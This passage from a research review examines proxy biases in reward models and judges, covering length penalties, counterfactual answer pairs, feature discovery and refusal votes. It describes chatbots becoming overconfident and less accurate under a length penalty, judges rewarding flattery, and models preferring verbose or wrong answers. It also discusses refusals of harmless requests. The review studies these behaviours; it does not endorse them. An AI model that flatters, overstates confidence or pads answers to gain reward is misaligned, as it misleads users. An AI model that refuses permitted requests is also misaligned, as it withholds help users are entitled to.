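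### When a penalty on length changes other habits

All of these methods are evaluated partly by whether the reward still depends on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this test can't show whether a correction worked. Surface features tend to occur together, so a developer who stops rewarding one may change how much the chatbot uses another, and possibly make its answers worse.

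They demonstrated this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot and Skywork, a recent open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and repeated the training four times at each setting.

| After training | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the chatbot stated in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
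| Chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answering in its own words | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the chatbot became more confident and much less accurate. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the correction harmless. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. A likely reason is that short answers leave less room to express doubt, and earlier work had found that reward models tend to score confident answers more highly.

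The formula for the optimum shows how this can happen. In the simplified model that Lamparth and colleagues use for their proof, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, another surface feature (confidence, say) and its true quality, and all three follow normal distributions. Removing length from the reward changes the average of either remaining feature by:

−(covariance of that feature with length) / β

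The covariance is positive if longer answers tend to have more of the feature and negative if they tend to have less. It describes the starting chatbot's own answers, so the same correction can have four different outcomes.

| Among the starting chatbot's answers, the longer ones are | Quality after the correction | Confidence after the correction | The researchers' name for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
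| Worse, and equally confident | Rises | Unchanged | Successful mitigation |
| Worse, and more confident | Rises | Falls | Contaminated success |
| Slightly better, and more confident | Falls | Falls | Bias substitution |
| Better, and equally confident | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

The reward model and the correction are the same in all four rows, so testing them on a fixed set of answers gives the same results each time, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. Only the chatbot differs, so the developer has to either look at what it writes after training or estimate the outcome in advance. An analyst can make that estimate by taking test answers from the starting chatbot and reweighting them with the same formula, but it becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting chatbot rarely gives. This is another reason to collect comparisons on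 answers from the model that the developer intends to train.

### Corrections that passed their own test

The researchers also re-tested two published corrections on five reward models. They used best-of-N selection, in which a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. One correction estimates how the reward varies with length across all the answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval benchmark prompts, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

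Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newest reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On a set of school mathematics problems, all five models scored longer answers higher, and the four newest did so more strongly than before. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both select among answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that matters. The pooled figure also includes differences between prompts, which Bradley–Terry scores don't measure.

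Removing the trend had mixed effects on quality. Length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rates fell below their starting point for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems dropped by 3.6 points for one. The other correction, which removes a direction associated with the bias from the reward model's internal representation, still improved results for four of the five models.

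Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none had measured enough to rule out a shift to another feature. Five showed quality falling in at least one setting, two of them only in the re-tests. Twelve showed that the optimised answers had improved, but reported too little about their other features. The remaining thirteen hadn't measured quality after optimisation. The survey doesn't show that most corrections fail, because a missing measurement isn't evidence of harm.

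The name "substitution" also implies more than the experiment establishes. The definition counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease, so it doesn't require the chatbot to have found a new way to raise its score. The chatbot might have expressed more confidence because that earned reward, or simply because shorter answers left less room for caveats. The loss of accuracy on TriviaQA could also be a direct result of writing less. The experiment used one small chatbot, one reward model and a fixed penalty per token, which is cruder than an adaptive method like Bu's.

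A length penalty might also affect flattery. The team analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged the author of every post to be at fault. Answers that took the author's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. Explaining to someone why they behaved badly takes more words, so a length penalty could favour agreeing with them. The training experiment found no significant change in flattery, but the risk is still worth checking for.

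### When longer is better and when it is only longer

The covariance formula turns the question into one a developer can investigate: among the answers a chatbot would give to a particular request, are the longer ones better? This can depend on both the chatbot and the request.

Singhal's team published some of a chatbot's answers from before and after training on WebGPT's votes. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the original chatbot gave one sentence about muscle memory. The trained one began with muscle control, went on to medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. This answer is longer but no better, and its ending fits poorly with its beginning. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet would separate, the original chatbot chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained one correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails,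 then discussed glass, cups, sand and salt. This answer is both longer and better, but the improvement came from choosing the right mixture, and most of the extra text didn't contribute to it.

Extra length is justified when it meets a need of the user's, such as by covering an important point or working through steps that make the final answer more likely to be right. The TriviaQA result suggests that pressure to be brief can make answers worse even when the right answer is only a few words long. A correct and relevant answer can still be too long if the user has to search through it for the one thing they asked.

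To find out which applies, a developer can sample several answers from the chatbot to each of a few hundred deployment prompts, and have judges rate correctness and completeness separately from overall preference. For each kind of request, the developer then checks whether the ratings rise with length among answers to the same prompt:

- **The ratings keep rising.** A penalty on length would probably make the answers worse.
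- **They rise and then level off.** The reward for length should stop at about the same point.
- **They stay flat while the votes still favour longer answers.** The voters are probably rewarding padding, and a correction is justified.

Judges can mistake a full or confident answer for a correct one, as crowdworkers did in the study by Hosking and colleagues, so someone should check the facts in at least a sample of the answers.

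After applying a correction, the developer still has to test how it affects the chatbot's answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short round of training, with at least two different starting chatbots, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery along with correctness. Good results on these measures don't rule out problems with other features.

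## Changing one surface feature at a time

Votes on ordinary answers can't show whether a feature such as length made an answer win or just occurred alongside better content. To test this, an experimenter can write a counterfactual pair, two answers that differ in one feature while the content stays as constant as possible. If people or reward models consistently prefer the version with the feature, the feature is probably the cause, because the experimenter decided which version would have it.

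### Rewriting an answer twice

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos when it rewrites a text, whatever it was asked to change. Comparing the original with the rewrite would therefore mix the effect of the feature with the effect of the corrections. *RATE* instead rewrites the answer a second time, reversing the change, and compares the two rewrites.

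Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model adds 0.3 points for extra length and 0.5 for clean spelling:

1. The original answer is short and has typos. It scores 2.0.
2. The first rewrite is long and has no typos. It scores 2.8.
3. The second rewrite is short again but still has no typos. It scores 2.5.

Comparing the first rewrite with the original suggests that length adds 0.8 points to the score. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct figure, 0.3. The difference between the two rewrites' scores, averaged over many prompts, estimates the feature's effect on the score.

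Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must change the reward model's score by the same amount whether or not the answer has the feature. The first assumption may not hold for length. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and remove them when it shortens one, and a second rewrite doesn't cancel this difference.

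### A pair written for length

Here is a pair of answers, written by hand, to the question "Can I freeze cooked rice?"

**Short version (32 words):** Yes. Cool the rice quickly, put it in the freezer within an hour of cooking, and eat it within a month. Reheat it until it is steaming hot all the way through.

**Long version (69 words):** Yes, you can certainly freeze cooked rice. After cooking, you should cool the rice quickly, and then you should put it in the freezer within an hour of the time when it finished cooking. Once the rice is in the freezer, you should eat it within a month. When the time comes to eat it, you should reheat the rice until it is steaming hot all the way through.

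Both versions give the same advice, but they differ in more than length. "Certainly" sounds more confident. The long version repeats the question, so it makes sense on its own, and it states slightly more clearly that the month starts when the rice goes into the freezer. Its repeated "you should" may sound gentler or more nagging than a plain instruction. It also contains fewer facts per word, which is unavoidable when a longer answer gives the same facts.

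This pair tests whether judges like padding. Even if they choose the short version, they may still prefer long answers that contain more detail. One way to test that is to cut useful content. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, includes some pairs with an expanded answer and others with a truncated one. A judge that simply likes length should prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair, while one that responds to quality should reject both the padded answer and the truncated one. In the rice example, the truncated version could omit the advice on reheating.

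Asking a model for a new, longer answer gives even less control, because the new answer can differ in substance too. *JudgmentBench* had 12 annotators compare its best answers with weaker ones regenerated at greater length. The researchers acknowledge that the result doesn't separate length bias from quality.

### Five features in Flattery, Fluff, and Fog

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) give the most detailed comparison of people and reward models on such pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They tested five features with 100 questions each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Arena. For sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, 78 written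 by people and 22 generated.

GPT-4o answered each question and then rewrote the answer twice.

| Feature | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Make it longer and change nothing else | Make it shorter and change nothing else |
| Structure | Make it more structured and change nothing else | Remove the structure |
| Jargon | Use technical terms for an expert audience | Use simple words for a general audience |
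| Sycophancy | Validate the user's view and mirror their language | Remove the agreeable language |
| Vagueness | Mention many aspects without much detail | Explain the most relevant aspect in depth, at about the same length |

For the second structure rewrite, the appendix prints the instruction for removing agreeable language, presumably by mistake. If the team used that instruction, the answers meant to be plain may have kept their lists.

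The team relied on the double rewrite to keep other features constant, but it doesn't always do that. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short version says that exercise helps the heart, muscles and stress. The long version adds examples, a recommendation of 30 minutes a day and a mention of the hormone cortisol, so it is also more informative and more technical. The vagueness instructions deliberately change the content, so those pairs test a choice between breadth and depth.

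### How people judged the pairs

For every feature except vagueness, the team recruited 300 people in the United States and Britain through the research site Prolific. Three people judged each pair, and each had to choose either answer or a tie and explain the choice. Nobody could judge more than three pairs per feature, which limited the influence of any one person's taste. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because the questions needed specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about, so their votes are weaker evidence of what other people prefer.

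| Feature | Reward models chose the altered answer | People chose it | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 80.7% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 71.9% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 77.3% |
| Sycophancy | Somewhat less often than people | About 50% | 74.1% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 85.7% |

The scoring method inflates the agreement figures. Bharadwaj and colleagues removed ties and three-way splits, then scored a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as two thirds. The lowest possible average is therefore 67%, and three judges choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%. Agreement on the length and sycophancy pairs was no higher than that. The votes still generally lean against the longer answers, but the majority choice on any one of those pairs is an unreliable standard for judging a reward model.

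The human percentages also seem to exclude ties. The figure for length matches 30 of 89 pairs and the figure for jargon matches 19 of 91, where 89 and 91 are the numbers of pairs that had a winner. Even if all 11 undecided length pairs had gone to the longer answer, people would have chosen it only 41% of the time, well below the reward models' 60.1%.

### How far the models departed from people

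The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were trained on the same public data. On average, their choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The rate was about 15% for structure, because people liked the structured answers too. For jargon and vagueness it was above 50%, which is worse than chance.

Human votes are needed to judge whether a reward model is biased toward a feature. The reward models chose the technical version slightly less than half the time, but people chose it only about a fifth of the time, so the models favored jargon more than people did. The models' 89.5% preference for structure, however, matches people's preference in these pairs.

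The team also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as automated judges. Their choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. They also chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly divided. A developer who used these judges instead of human voters would have rewarded flattery that people did not especially want, though newer models may behave differently.

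Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured each feature in the two answers and correlated the difference with the preferences. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for the reward models, which tended to favor the features, and −0.12 for people, who slightly disfavored them. People liked structure but disliked jargon, so their small average doesn't mean they were nearly indifferent to each feature.

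### Whose preferences were in the training data?

To find where the reward models' preferences came from, the team examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one answer was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn and amplify both preferences, as it does with length.

Models chose most of these winners, although the paper describes them as the choices of human annotators. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the sources of the data's first release. In that release, another reward model, ArmoRM, picked the winner in 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs and GPT-4 labelled 8,504, so models supplied 83% of the labels. The study used a later release, but if its composition was similar, the imbalances mainly reflect other models' preferences, which the new reward models may have inherited.

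Imbalance alone doesn't explain the disagreements with people either. Structure had a larger imbalance than jargon, yet reward models and people agreed most on structure. Comparing winners and losers in the training data is also correlational, so confounders may affect the results. Changing the data and retraining the models is a better test of the data's influence.

### Adding counterexamples to training

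The team looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature. They then had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer and kept the original winner. Further training on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature, including some ordinary Arena pairs for structure and jargon, changed the reward models' choices as follows. The figures are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

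| Feature | Change in how often models chose the altered answer | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

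After training, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement is clear only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the models chose the longer answer less often, but the data don't show that they agreed with people more. The intervals may be wider than necessary because they treat the results before and after training as separate samples, although both come from the same pairs.

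The added examples always put the feature in the losing answer, so they teach a reward model to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This works for jargon, which people disliked. It is riskier for structure, where the models already matched people's preferences and further change would probably make them worse. Adding the feature to the winning answer in some pairs and the losing answer in others would teach the model that the feature is a poor guide to quality.

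### Concise, wrong and verbose answers

Human votes are unnecessary when a question has a known answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school mathematics problems to test whether length could make a reward model prefer a wrong solution. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team selected one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The team then had the same model rewrite the correct solutions at greater length, telling it to keep the answer. The longer versions averaged 477 words.

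The reward models compared the wrong solution with each of the two correct ones. If length didn't influence them, they should choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

| Reward model | Chose the concise correct solution | Chose the verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
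| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that one was much longer. The four newer reward models instead more often preferred the wrong solution when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to reduce the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

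Penalising a 477-word solution to a simple problem is reasonable unless the penalty outweighs correctness. However, the verbosity prompt also asked for more explanation and context, and a small model may have made mistakes while adding them. Including a verbose wrong solution would make the test more informative, because if the newer models penalise length itself, they should mark that solution down too.

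The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* preferred longer answers, so the direction of the bias varies between models. The two studies used different reward models and different kinds of questions, and either difference could explain the contrast.

### Real votes against the longer answer

Rewritten answers may not resemble what chatbots normally produce. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses existing Arena votes to build a test called Arena-StyleConflict. It contains 1,000 pairs of answers from single-turn English conversations with no code and a clear winner. In each pair, the losing answer was at least 1.3 times as long as the winning one and had at least as much Markdown formatting.

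Five reward models agreed with the user on 20.3% to 50.7% of these pairs, averaging 32.8%. The test includes only votes that went against length and formatting, so these low scores don't mean the models do worse than guessing on votes in general. Always choosing the shorter answer would score 100% on this test, and always choosing the longer one would score 0%. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a language model told to prefer longer answers reproduces 57.1% of Arena's votes overall.

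A reward model could score badly on a test even if it perfectly predicted what most users prefer. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the longer answer in each of 1,000 pairs, and one user votes on each pair. About 400 votes would go to the shorter answer. If the test used only those pairs, the model would get every one wrong because it correctly predicted the majority preference.

The BiasReducer method, which adjusts the last step of a reward model's scoring, raised the average from 32.8% to 50.8%. A method that only made the models dislike length would also raise this average. Better evidence comes from chatbots trained with one of the reward models before and after its adjustment. With the adjusted version, one chatbot's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and an automated judge rated their quality slightly higher. A second chatbot's answers also became shorter, with almost the same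 quality rating.

A fairer test would include both votes for longer answers and votes for shorter ones. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter, then tried a simple penalty for each character.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the better answer was longer | Accuracy when it was shorter | Difference |
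|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | +17.2 |
| FsfairX with penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | +8.3 |
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | +0.6 |
| GRM with penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | −2.9 |

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses this difference to measure length bias, and a negative value means a bias towards shorter answers. The penalty reduced FsfairX's bias but gave GRM, which had almost none, a small bias towards shorter answers. A test using only pairs with a shorter winner would have shown an improvement for both. The difference is still only correlational, because the two groups of pairs may also differ in difficulty.

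### What each design can detect

| Design | Standard for the right choice | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | The majority of three people | Whether adding a feature sways models more than people | Other changes made by the rewrite, and how the feature works in ordinary answers |
| Triplets in *One Bias After Another* | A known solution | Whether liking or disliking length lets a wrong answer win | What people prefer, and questions with no checkable answer |
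| Arena-StyleConflict | One user's vote | Whether a model follows length and formatting when a real user did not | An excessive dislike of length, and the reason for the vote |

An Arena vote doesn't show whether the longer answer lost because of its length or because it was wrong. A pair rewritten to differ only in padding can isolate the effect of padding but doesn't show how often it decides real votes, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

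An experimenter can also reduce the influence of one feature on the test of another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) alters answers from HelpSteer3 to test features such as citations and concrete detail, and excludes pairs with large differences in length from those tests. This prevents a preference for length from being mistaken for a preference for citations, but it controls only for confounders the experimenter thought of. All of these designs also require someone to suspect a feature before testing it.

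## Finding proxy features that nobody listed in advance

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues describe a way to identify suspect features from the data itself. They tried it on seven preference datasets, including Arena's votes, Anthropic's comparisons, PRISM, Community Alignment, and pairs of Reddit comments in which the one with more upvotes counts as the winner.

### From two answers to a named feature

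The method starts with an embedding model that turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The team subtracted answer B's numbers from answer A's. The result describes how the answers differ, but in a form people couldn't interpret.

They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it as closely as it can. This one was "sparse" because it had to rebuild each difference from 32 values, of which usually only about four were nonzero. To do this for thousands of pairs, the network has to find differences that recur.

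Each of the 32 values measures how much the two answers differ on one feature. It is positive if answer A has more of the feature, negative if B does, and zero if they don't differ. Suppose a pair has +2 for feature 5, −1 for feature 19 and 0 for the rest. If feature 5 turns out to be formatting and feature 19 clarifying questions, then A has more formatting and B asks more clarifying questions.

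The second step names the features, which so far have only numbers. GPT-5 read five pairs with high values for a feature and described what set the answers apart. GPT-5-mini then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer fitted the description better. The team kept a name only if these marks correlated with the feature's values more than chance could explain. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the team replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, only about 5 did. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports a similar contrast, 18 against 4, from using the method to study AI judges.

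Only the third step uses the votes. It is a regression with length held constant, much like Arena's:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in word count)

Movva and colleagues ran the analysis separately for each feature, so the estimates for overlapping features partly count the same effect and can't be added together. They report how much answer A's win rate changes when A has the feature, compared with when B has it. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, a change of −31 percentage points means that, between two answers of equal length, the one with the feature wins about 34.5% of the time and the other about 65.5%.

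### Checking the answers before paying for votes

The first two steps find a dataset's measurable preferences, the features that differ between the answers in a pair. The third step finds its expressed preferences, the features that predict which answer people chose. The first two steps need only prompts and answers, so a developer can generate a few thousand pairs, look at the list of features, and change how the answers are produced before hiring any annotators.

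This check would have shown, without any votes, that PRISM's answers differed mostly in style and Community Alignment's in content. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* why they collected Community Alignment's answers differently. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in values within each country, but the English answers of 21 language models almost all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss" may want a reply that draws on their faith, which such models would rarely offer.

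When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models trained on answers produced this way also learned people's differing values much better than models trained on answers sampled from all 21 models. The percentages are approximate because an AI judge classified the values, with 80% to 91% accuracy on examples the researchers labelled.

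Asking for diversity can also create contrasts of little use. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability won 34 points less often. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit and got advice on renting or buying second-hand, and another asked how to build a website and read about renewable-powered hosting. Three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-wing, so Movva and colleagues think they rejected these answers as irrelevant rather than for political reasons. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability in answers where it matters. The feature would have appeared on the list before anyone voted, when the answers were still easy to replace.

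### How well the features predict votes

The team tested the features by using them to predict votes, and scored the predictions by AUC (area under the curve). Given one pair that A won and one that B won, the AUC is the chance that the model gives A a higher probability of winning the first pair than the second, so guessing scores 0.5.

The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. They therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but this share varied greatly between datasets. On Arena, the features scored 0.700 and the reward model 0.716, so a short list of features predicted votes almost as well as the reward model did. On Anthropic's comparisons, the scores were 0.587 and 0.789, and the features missed most of what the reward model had learned.

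A second test used the explanations that some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. GPT-5 compared 5,000 of these with the roughly four features active in each pair and found at least one match in 60.4% of cases. When it was given four random inactive features instead, the rate was 33.3%. For example, one annotator chose a cycling itinerary because its list format made the route easier to follow, and the matching feature was the use of lists instead of prose.

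The difference is good evidence that the features describe things annotators noticed, but weaker evidence about why they voted as they did. GPT-5 was instructed to count a match even if the annotator liked something that the feature's name described as absent. As with HelpSteer's written justifications, people also may not know their own reasons. The high rate for random features also shows that some names are broad enough to fit many explanations.

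Three outside researchers then rated the names of 47 features that predicted votes. They found all 47 easy to interpret and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer, but they didn't check the names against the answers.

### What the votes favoured

| Dataset | The answer… | Change in win rate, in points | Share of pairs that differ on this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
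| Arena | hedges or adds disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| Arena | uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Anthropic | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | uses prose instead of lists | −48 | 16% |
| Reddit | uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some of these results, such as the preference for formatting, confirm effects that earlier studies had looked for and found. The strongest effect on Arena was voters' dislike of refusals. They also disliked answers that avoided sexual content (−14 points), and this effect remained after the team removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

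To compare tastes across datasets, the team chose 12 general features and had GPT-5-mini label them in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Several effects differed in direction between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in Anthropic's data. Arena's voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators disliked more than any other feature.

Developers often combine such datasets, so one part of the training data may reward a trait that another penalises. People with the same preferences could still produce these conflicts, because Anthropic and Arena asked different questions. The prompts also differ, and a joke that suits a Reddit thread may be unwelcome in a conversation about abortion.

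### Annotators who prefer paragraphs

Averages also hide differences within a dataset. Community Alignment records who cast each vote, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate weight for each annotator:

P(A wins) = σ(α + β<sub>annotator</sub> × feature + γ × difference in word count)

They assumed that the annotators' weights follow a normal distribution and estimated its mean and standard deviation for each feature. A large standard deviation means that people's tastes differ. The feature for prose instead of lists had the largest standard deviation, 0.42, nearly twice that of any other feature. Its mean was −0.37, so most people preferred lists, but they estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. This is close to the share of a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation that lies above zero, so it is best read as an estimate from the model, not a count of annotators.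 The preference also varied with age, education and gender.

A chatbot trained on the average would give lists to almost everyone. The team instead learned each annotator's own weight for this feature from up to 16 of their conversations, leaving all the other weights fixed. This raised the AUC on the annotator's remaining votes by up to 1.1%. When there were only a few conversations to learn from, it helped to pick those whose answers differed most in layout. The gain is small, but a developer can limit the adjustment to features that are safe to personalise, such as layout, and exclude politics, where giving people only what they like could create an echo chamber.

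### Reversing a thousand votes

The team also used the refusal feature to change what a reward model learned from Arena. They ranked pairs by the strength of the feature, reversed the votes on up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked pairs, and trained a small Llama reward model on the edited data. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Scores on other skills, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

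The original 8.9% shows how strongly a reward model can learn this preference from ordinary votes. The corrected model still failed more than half of the safety questions. The paper does not compare reversing the 1,000 pairs with dropping them, which would show how much of the gain came from the reversal. It also does not report separately whether the new model had begun to favour refusals of harmless requests.

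Reversing votes also changes rankings. When the team recalculated Arena-style ratings with the same 1,000 votes reversed, the ratings of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Movva and colleagues chose the feature after reading examples, then used its values to select which votes to treat as wrong and reverse. They call these votes misaligned, but the voters had answered the question Arena asked them. Reversing the highest-ranked votes also treats very different cases alike. In one of the paper's examples, the winning story hinted at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog, and many developers would want a refusal there. In another, the winner was a mock interview with a plane-crash survivor who seems to have eaten her companions. That is dark comedy, and a user could reasonably say that the refusal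 was the mistake.

People may also vote against a refusal because they dislike its manner. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants reacted most negatively to flat refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that users were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, and that explanations made occasional refusals more acceptable. If the losing refusal was curt, reversing the vote trains the reward model to score curt refusals higher. Asking people to compare two refusals of the same request would show which kind they prefer without rewarding harmful content.

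Using an AI judge instead of human voters replaces their preferences with the judge's. Wedgwood and colleagues compared AI judges with human voters on 27,734 pairs. For answers that fulfilled harmful or inappropriate requests instead of refusing, the change in win rate was about six points lower with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 than with human voters.

A developer may have good reasons to overrule voters, especially when an answer could hurt someone else. But the new label then records the developer's policy, and anyone using the data needs to be able to distinguish that from a user's preference. They can if the original vote is kept and the policy decision is stored separately.

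*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to stop a model learning an unwanted feature without reversing people's recorded votes. A developer can filter out data in which the feature explains the preference, or subtract the feature's score from the reward. The researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training data, then tried to suppress them. Most of their methods greatly reduced the traits, but filtering out individual tokens was less reliable for traits that run through a whole answer. Subtracting a score works like the length penalties described earlier and could likewise change the model's other habits.

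### Asking a language model for the principles

A different method skips the autoencoder and asks a language model to explain the votes. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses it to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start with the judgements and work back to the principles:

1. A language model reads each pair with its vote and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
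2. A program groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to the whole dataset, choosing an answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The method keeps the principles that reproduce the votes best and drops any that apply to less than 10% of pairs.

To test whether the principles were informative, the researchers reversed the votes in a dataset of 648 pairs, derived principles from half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed votes without the principles and 61% when it followed them. On the original votes, the principles did not clearly improve agreement, because the model's choices already matched most of the annotators' preferences.

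Some of the principles described proxy features. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the Arena votes to which it applied, and one favouring numbered lists matched 62.3%.

Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using ten features per method on each. With length held constant, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 features helped to predict votes, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. The principles did not include Arena's preferences for formatting and against refusals. The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder, because the team chose its features by the size of their regression weights and then scored both methods with a regression. When all the features for a dataset went into one regression, 34 of the autoencoder's features and 21 of the principles still helped to predict votes, so each method found something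 the other had missed.

The principles need far less data. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two Arena users from 9 and 12 votes, although they had no further votes from those users to test the constitutions on. But the method needs votes from the start, so it can't check a set of answers before people have voted on them.

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit built on this method that can also test a fixed list of traits. On Arena, structured formatting scored 0.17 and verbosity 0.16, while refusing to answer scored only −0.05. The low score for refusals can be consistent with the finding that they matter most, because the toolkit multiplies a trait's agreement with the votes, beyond chance, by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguishes the answers. An answer that wins 34.5% of the time has an agreement of −0.31 on this scale,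 and multiplying that by the 16% of pairs in which the autoencoder's refusal feature was active gives −0.05. Refusing greatly lowers an answer's chance of winning, but most pairs contain no refusal. A developer worried about safety therefore needs the agreement figure, while the combined score suits one who wants to know what drives most votes.

### Names, causes and prompts

Both methods find only correlations, so learning what caused the votes still takes an experiment, such as one using counterfactual pairs. Several lists of principles may also fit the same votes equally well.

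The names are also less precise than they look. With 300 test pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 between a name and its feature is enough to pass the team's check, and the average correlation was 0.33. A feature called "refuses user's request" may therefore also respond to other things. Movva and colleagues treat the names as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of values for a feature before acting on its name.

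The autoencoder works best on matters of taste. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is right. Confident answers could have much the same embeddings whether they are correct or wrong.

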